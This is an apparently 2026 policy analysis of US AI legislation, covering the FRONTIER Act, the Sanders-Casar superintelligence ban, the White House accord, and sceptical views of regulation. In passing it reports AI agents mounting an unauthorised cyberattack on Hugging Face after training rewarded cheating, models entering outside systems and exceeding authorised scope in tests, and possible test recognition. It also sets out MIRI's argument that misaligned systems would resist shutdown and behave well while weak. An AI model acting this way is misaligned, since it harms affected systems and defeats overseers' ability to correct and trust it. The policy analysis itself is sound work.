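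At the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, a technology trade group, argued that differing state rules are hard to follow and cost small businesses the most. This argument applies better to AI law in general than to these three laws, which mainly cover very large companies and are already much alike. The CCIA also estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

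The stronger case for national rules is that the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than the state laws in important ways. No state lets an official order a company to stop training a model, or requires an outside party to judge whether a safety plan is adequate.

But the bill's ban on state obligations would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. If the ban covers existing laws, as Trahan's office seems to assume, companies could go up to a year without an enforceable duty to have a plan. Verification would take longer. Regulations would be due within 180 days, then the under secretary would have to license a verifier, and companies would have up to a year after that to hire one. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the regulations took the full 180 days, companies might not need a verifier until the end of 2028 or later.

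On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would address the wider problem by turning the ban into "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would give way to the federal 72 hours, but a state could set a deadline of 48 hours. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require better audits but set lower penalties, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law was more protective.

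### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it would regulate a few companies without burdening the rest. Rep. Jay Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, says he prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty states' laws.

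The large AI companies agree with part of this. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, which is consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier, when it argued that federal agencies had the right expertise. National rules could also benefit the company by replacing stricter state laws, so its support is most informative when a rule would constrain it, such as by requiring a safety case that a reviewer could reject. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing.

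Republican leaders were less willing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported, and the House left for its election recess without voting on any of these bills.

Another proposal would rely less on examiners. WLRN reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were revising an AI bill that Klobuchar and Thune introduced in 2023, but had not yet introduced the new version. According to unnamed sources, drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms their models cause. This would put the duty on the people who know most about each model, although they may not know how to mitigate harms from a system much smarter than they are.

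By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Its sponsors were still asking for a vote in September. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

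Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would protect stronger state laws and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Auditors could then find out how much of a company's research was done by AI, and which decisions people still made, before having to rely on AI to explain the rest.

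## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would forbid anyone from building a superintelligence and require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval requirement could keep a model off the market merely because nobody could tell whether it was safe, which neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act would do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the ban in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

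### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause work on other advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that were still unreleased. Afterwards, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop these systems and its approval to deploy them.

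The department would have a secretary in the president's cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Casar did not want to rely only on auditors paid by the companies. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he compared AI with nuclear technology, which has its own federal regulator.

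Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people acting on their own. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

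### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors published one definition when they announced the bill on 3 September and a different one when they introduced it. The first is in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second is in their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

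| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones | An AI that "exceeds" human ones |
| Range of abilities | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Or, whatever its general ability | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" |

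The most important change is from matching people to exceeding them. The first definition would have banned any system as good as people at a broad range of tasks, which describes AGI and arguably some models already in use. The later definition is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but it doesn't specify whether a system has to exceed an average person or the best expert in each field.

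A system could qualify by meeting the criterion in the last row alone. An AI that could design a devastating virus but was poor at everything else might be banned as a superintelligence. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is narrower, because a system must have all three of its characteristics. It also has milder consequences, since that bill would only provide for the study of superintelligence.

Neither version of the Sanders-Casar definition depends on whether the system does what its operators intend. A company that solved superalignment and built a superintelligence that followed instructions perfectly would still violate the ban. That seems deliberate, because Casar warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and solving superalignment would deal only with the rogue AI.

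The bill also bans systems that show early signs of superintelligence. The signs listed in HK01's Hong Kong report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* are evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. Some of these have already happened, such as the unauthorised cyberattack by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so this part of the bill could affect companies well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

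Under the bill, the department would supervise the removal of such capabilities. Getting a model to stop resisting shutdown is a different kind of task from removing its knowledge of weapons. It is an alignment problem, and officials could supervise a solution only if one existed. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built despite the ban. If the system resisted, people would have to overpower something much smarter than themselves.

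### The threshold for the pause

A developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training it, which makes a ban based on ability hard to enforce in advance. The pause avoids this problem because it is based on training compute, which a company can calculate before training starts. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the other federal bills, and the secretary would adjust it every year.

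A standard estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns. For each training token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to correct the model. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction counts toward the total.

| Model | Training compute | Covered by the pause? |
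|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 25 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate by the research group Epoch AI. If it is right, the pause would cover even models no more capable than GPT-4, which was more than three years old when Sanders introduced the bill. The public could presumably keep using models already released, but companies could not update them. By The Standard's description, the bar on updates would include fine-tuning a model to fix a safety fault.

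The length of the pause is hard to predict because it depends on hiring as well as rule-making. The president would choose the secretary, and a president who opposed the law could appoint someone who would write lenient rules quickly or raise the threshold. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave the department understaffed.

### Why its supporters want a ban

Sanders and Casar base their case mainly on recent events. They point to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got into outside systems during tests, and argue that companies that promised to stop if their models became unsafe have not acted on those promises. These incidents are good evidence that companies need stricter supervision, but justifying a permanent ban also requires an argument that nobody can make superintelligence safe enough to try.

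The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made that argument for years. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They don't write the model's goals, and they can't read them from those numbers. Since many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, MIRI thinks present methods are very unlikely to produce the one the developers intended. A capable system with a different goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both are useful for almost any goal.

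MIRI then argues that people could not learn from the failure. OpenAI was able to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face and study what had gone wrong. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop its operators from doing that, so their alignment method would have to work the first time it mattered. Earlier successes would offer little reassurance, because a system too weak to overpower people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and nobody can safely test what happens when a system first becomes strong enough.

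Losing the chance to try again greatly reduces the chance of success. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working each time, independently. Engineers who can survive four failures and try a fifth time have an 83% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.7⁵). If the first failure is final, they have a 30% chance.

The July attack supports MIRI's claim about goals, since OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that nobody wanted. Chen and colleagues' August experiments are some evidence against it, because the agents' repairs to ten faults carried over to benchmarks they had never seen. But those were small models, and MIRI would expect weak models to be correctable. This makes MIRI's argument difficult to test, because good behaviour today is consistent both with its view and with alignment going well.

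Whether failure would be final depends on how abruptly systems become too strong to correct. If abilities grow unevenly, developers might first see serious failures that people could survive and learn from. Christiano is somewhere in between, and doubts that any current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. A person can support a ban without sharing MIRI's near-certainty, because odds like Christiano's would be unacceptable for any other technology that could kill everyone.

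### A ban with no way out

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which also called for a prohibition. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public firmly supported building it.

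The Sanders-Casar bill has a condition for ending the pause but apparently none for ending the ban. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that only another act of Congress could reverse the ban. Sanders knew that a ban could be conditional, because *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill he proposed in March, quotes the statement with its condition.

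The two approaches might not differ much for years, since scientists are far from agreeing that superintelligence can be built safely. But the statement gives alignment researchers a goal, because the prohibition would end if they solved the problem and convinced their colleagues and the public. The bill has no such condition, so they would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

A reason to leave the condition out is that somebody would have to decide when a consensus existed, and companies with a lot of money at stake would press for an early decision. A vote in Congress is at least a clear procedure. The sponsors could keep that safeguard and still recognise a solution by requiring the department to report regularly on whether the scientific case for the ban still held.

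### Objections to the definition and the threshold

Critics object that superintelligence has no agreed definition. The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries only experts can interpret, and that waiting for proof that a system is superintelligent may mean acting too late.

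This is a good defence of letting a regulator decide whether to approve a system. It is a weaker defence of prison sentences, because people need fair warning of what is a crime, and US courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give it. The recklessness requirement helps a little, because a researcher who had no reason to think her model would exceed human abilities would probably not be reckless. The department could help more by telling companies in advance which projects it considered legal.

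Another objection is that better training methods will let companies build dangerous systems with less compute than the threshold. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over four years, and the pause or the approval rules would no longer cover it.

The bill addresses this with the yearly adjustment. This is more flexible than the FRONTIER Act, whose under secretary could only raise the compute threshold. But to keep up with improvements at that rate for five years, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁵/3⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Training a one-billion-parameter model on about seven trillion tokens takes that much compute. Many universities and small companies could do this, so the government would have to monitor far more people than at 10²⁵.

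A ban on early signs of superintelligence would catch some efficient models that the threshold missed, if someone tested them. MIRI's supporters tend to accept that compute limits alone won't last, and some would also restrict research into more efficient methods. That would intrude on science far more than anything the sponsors have described.

### Objections about other countries and lost research

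An American law can't stop a company in another country from building superintelligence. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, doubted that China would hold back because the United States had limited itself. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Casar wants a treaty with China that each side could verify, and says American restraint would show China he is serious about a deal.

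He also argues that a US pause would slow China directly because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. He may be partly right, since a developer that learns from another company's models has less to copy once that company stops releasing better ones. But existing American models would remain available, so Chinese developers could keep closing the gap until they caught up, and would then have to make progress on their own. The plan therefore depends much more on the treaty than on this slowdown. Without the treaty, a permanent American ban might change who built superintelligence first, and the new developer's overseers would face the same alignment problem.

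The objection most relevant to superalignment is that researchers need to study powerful models. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, which by Epoch's estimate would exceed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic had one model write training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the pause would almost certainly have stopped that too. The pause would also make faults that appear only in the most capable models harder to investigate.

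Much of the other research could continue. The student models in Anthropic's April trial had four billion parameters and would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. If the secretary lowered the threshold to 4 × 10²², however, they would reach it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with improvements in efficiency would therefore restrict more alignment research.

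The ban on recursive self-improvement conflicts more directly with superalignment research. Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". An automated alignment researcher good enough for OpenAI's 2023 plan could also help develop new AI, so the bill might outlaw the main proposed method for aligning a superintelligence.

Someone persuaded by MIRI would not see this as a loss. They would argue that if present methods can't instil the right goals in AI, research on larger models mostly helps companies build more capable ones, and handing the research to AI brings the danger closer. In their view, it would be better to spend decades on the problem, working with systems people can still control. This position is consistent, but it assumes that people would use the time. The sponsors' summary of the bill doesn't mention money for alignment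 research, and companies would have less reason to pay for it if they could never sell the result.

### Support and prospects after the midterms

Some AI company employees support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. These endorsements are too few to establish how common such views are among AI company staff.

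According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, HK01 reported. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original House sponsors, called for a pause, industry regulation and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Sanders and Casar had said before the election that the bill should be a priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

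The election is hard to read as a vote for the ban. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and they could reject a data centre without having any opinion on superintelligence. The results may still make politicians more willing to oppose AI companies.

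The bill would also need more than a majority to pass. Both versions were still in committee in November, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may have meant AI in general, since he also announced that government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". Either way, a veto seems likely, and overriding one would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. An override would need many Republicans to support a law much stricter than the ones their leaders declined to bring to a vote in 2026.

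Casar has also demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies testify under oath about safety incidents. The new majority could more easily act on this demand, because a committee can hold the hearing and issue subpoenas without the president's signature.

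## The White House accord and the case against binding law

While the AI bills were pending in Congress, the White House asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report, names the executives who signed as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive also attended the meeting, according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*, but Microsoft did not sign.

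"Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to use the phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" and called for a draft legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted such a definition, one law could promote "super intelligence" while another banned superintelligence, with very different meanings for the two terms.

### Four promises

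The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to:

1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to see that problems are fixed.
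3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the team and the auditors, and to make sure the company deals with what they find.

The first promise covers training, so it would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also explicitly mentions alignment, as few legal duties do. But each company decides what counts as robust, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but, as with the Illinois audit, controls that pass this test could still fail to contain a system much smarter than the controls' designers.

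Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, and Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. A company that broke its commitments might face legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. But it is uncertain whether that power covers a promise about model safety, and the accord is vague enough to make a breach hard to prove.

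### From the signing to December

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials lead it with him. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force has no statutory authority. It must report to the president within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

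At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that one was "model control and accountability". That is the closest the administration has come to taking up superalignment.

Clayton's remarks sound more like regulation than the accord does. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents by law. California already requires this for the most serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January.

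Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulator, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. That body has power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and lets the commission reject its rules. An AI equivalent would have neither mandatory membership nor a government agency able to reject its rules unless Congress provided for them.

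Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

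These dates are a real improvement on the September text. The auditors should be in place a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, and they will be hired a month before the companies have to settle the standards they write for themselves. The White House's statement does not commit anyone to publishing the auditors' findings.

### What voluntary promises were worth in 2026

The accord relies on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. OpenAI made its pledge of 20% of its compute that same July, and outsiders could never tell whether the company had kept it.

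In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic had made one of the more demanding promises, which was to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy, in force from 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But the commitment no longer applies in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

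Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work:

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
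| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved |

On the day of the accord, Sam Altman said, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." None of the three state laws would have required these pauses, and delaying a flagship model is expensive, so voluntary restraint has some substance.

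The pauses had surprisingly little to do with written pledges. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February and paused anyway in August. The pauses followed visible problems, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems or a model failing its tests, and each company then decided for itself when it was safe to resume. This gives some reason to expect restraint after the next visible failure, but much less when a model passes every test and the staff only suspect that it recognises the tests.

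### The administration's reasons

The administration has also tried to stop states from writing binding rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Finally, he asked for a legislative proposal to override such laws. The proposal matters most, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order without an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one.

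In June 2026 a second order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The order credits American leadership in AI partly to the administration's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". By September a coalition was asking the administration to publish its framework for those reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public needs to be able to oversee the government's part in the reviews as well.

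Trump gave his own reasons in a series of posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he said the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He argued that restrictions would help China and damage a source of growth that could outdo oil or the internet. He also called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

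The administration's own task force casts doubt on the claim that the government already has all the authority it needs. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. There would be no reason to ask this if existing powers were enough. Ohm also told the Senate that criminal law fits AI agents poorly. The president can act as a guardrail only on what somebody tells him, and in July even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack.

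Vice President JD Vance has been milder than Trump, saying the administration wants to regulate "smartly" (Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026)). The case against legislating is stronger than Trump's posts make it seem.

### If China keeps going

An American law binds American developers and leaves their Chinese rivals free to catch up. That matters for alignment as well as for trade, because a company with a year's lead can use part of that time to make its system safe. If it has no lead, pausing for that work lets a competitor that may take less care pull ahead. Anthropic's February policy follows the same logic. On this view, a law that eliminates the American lead also removes the time for safety research.

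A lead helps, however, only if someone is willing to give some of it up. On the day of the accord, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot". Such a lead should leave room for some rules, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He also said the race had a winner and a loser and no second place, which assumes that the winner controls what it has built.

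Suppose the good outcome is an American company getting to superintelligence first with a system that does what people intend. If q is the chance that the company is first and a is the chance that its system is aligned, then:

P(good outcome) = q × a

With q at 80% and a at 50%, the combined chance is 40%. A law that cut q to 70% would still be worth having if it raised a above about 57%. These numbers are invented, and how people weigh the outcomes will depend on whether they think a Chinese superintelligence would be nearly as bad as an uncontrolled one. But an argument that counts only the loss in q ignores any gain in a. That argument is strongest against a long unilateral pause and very weak against a duty to report incidents.

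China also has AI rules. Since August 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, though mainly to control what the chatbots say. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It is a small step, and Trump played it down within days, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

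### Rules that suit the largest companies

Another worry is that regulation would protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Compliance has fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Large companies can also lend regulators their experts and help draft the tests. A licence that only they can afford keeps newcomers out. Superalignment could suffer too, because if the law leaves only two or three developers, they may all use the same methods and make the same mistake, with fewer outsiders able to notice it.

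This is a good reason to be wary of licensing, and of thresholds as low as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. It is a much weaker argument against the state laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, or against the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The accord doesn't avoid the risk of capture either. Six of the largest AI companies will meet to agree on safety standards, without the public comment that a federal regulation normally requires. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could help, because companies are in a much safer legal position when the law requires them to slow down together than when they agree to it among themselves.

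### Writing rules for something nobody can describe

A law has to name something that an inspector can check, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar changed their definition in the three weeks between announcing their bill and introducing it. Safety methods also become outdated quickly. A law passed in 2023 might reasonably have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that this had become less reliable. Companies would have had to keep paying for the outdated check, and the public might have trusted it. If the wrong rule is hard to repeal, waiting for better knowledge could be more careful.

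Waiting to pass binding law makes sense if the technology will become easier to describe before it becomes dangerous. Most technologies do, because engineers learn from early versions. With superalignment, the worry is that AI systems will become harder to understand as they become more capable. Someone who accepts that can't also count on understanding them better later.

Legislators can also write rules about people without describing the system, such as who must report a break-in, who has the authority to stop a training run, and who pays for the damage. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted in the AP's report on the accord, wants "robust legal liability" together with regulation. Legislators can also require a safety case before training without predicting what the system will be like. The accord has the same difficulty as a statute, because its signatories promise controls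 to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", and nobody knows how to check that for a system beyond human judgement.

### If AI is a normal technology

There may be no superalignment problem to legislate about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-developed version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

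They object first to the idea of superintelligence itself. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine could be as far above people as people are above insects. In their view, people should worry about power, the ability to change the world, and intelligence is only one source of it. People are vastly more powerful than their ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools, and AI is another tool. AI systems should therefore be compared with people who are using AI themselves. In some tasks, such as predicting elections, chance also matters so much that extra intelligence would add little.

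Their second claim is that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because a new method has to become a product, then people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or a bank will not hand an AI system an important decision until it has proved reliable at lesser ones, so people get many chances to notice faults and limit what it can do. Engineers already have ways of controlling systems they don't fully trust, such as giving them only the access they need, monitoring them and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become controlling AI systems in ways like these.

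The comparison with people who use AI assumes that scalable oversight will work, and experiments so far support that assumption only in part. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate between two AI systems made people only modestly more accurate. The AI that helps people also has to be trustworthy, but the investigators of the July attack had to rely on one of the models that had carried it out.

The argument that adoption will be slow is good for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own systems very fast, as the quick rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests. OpenAI gave the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack the means to reach shared systems well before the model had proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sensible organisations to avoid this, but they could fairly answer that keeping agents properly separated is ordinary security engineering.

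Kapoor has since helped produce some of the best evidence for caution about the fast forecasts, a small trial in July 2026 in which agents misread the results of their own experiments. If that weakness persists, agents won't automate AI research soon, and the surveyed experts' forecast of AGI in about 2050 will look more sensible than it now does to people in San Francisco.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose using licences or limits on open models to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies. MIRI's supporters would say that nobody recovers from losing control of a superintelligence. If they are right, resilience would not help in that case, but it is still a sound approach to all lesser failures, which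 are the only kind that have happened so far.

It also does not justify leaving everything to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, recommend measures that include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 contains versions of all three. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations therefore give considerable support to modest binding laws, and very little to an administration that has ordered its lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

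### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, thinks human-level AI is possible but that large language models won't lead to it, and he was still saying so in September 2026. He believes models that learn mostly by predicting text lack a working understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory and a real ability to plan. He wants to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the actions that best meet a set of objectives, including safety limits. He has compared demands to make superhuman AI safe today with asking engineers to make jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the jet engine.

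If LeCun is right, the forecasts that extend current trends are wrong, and Congress has more time. Superalignment would still be a problem, but for a different kind of machine. Somebody would have to write objectives that a very capable planner couldn't satisfy in ways its designers would hate, and then check that it was following them.

He also believes that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not research. That division is sensible for a system that recommends loans or reads X-rays, but it doesn't cover harm done during testing, as at Hugging Face, when there are no users whose conduct a law could regulate.
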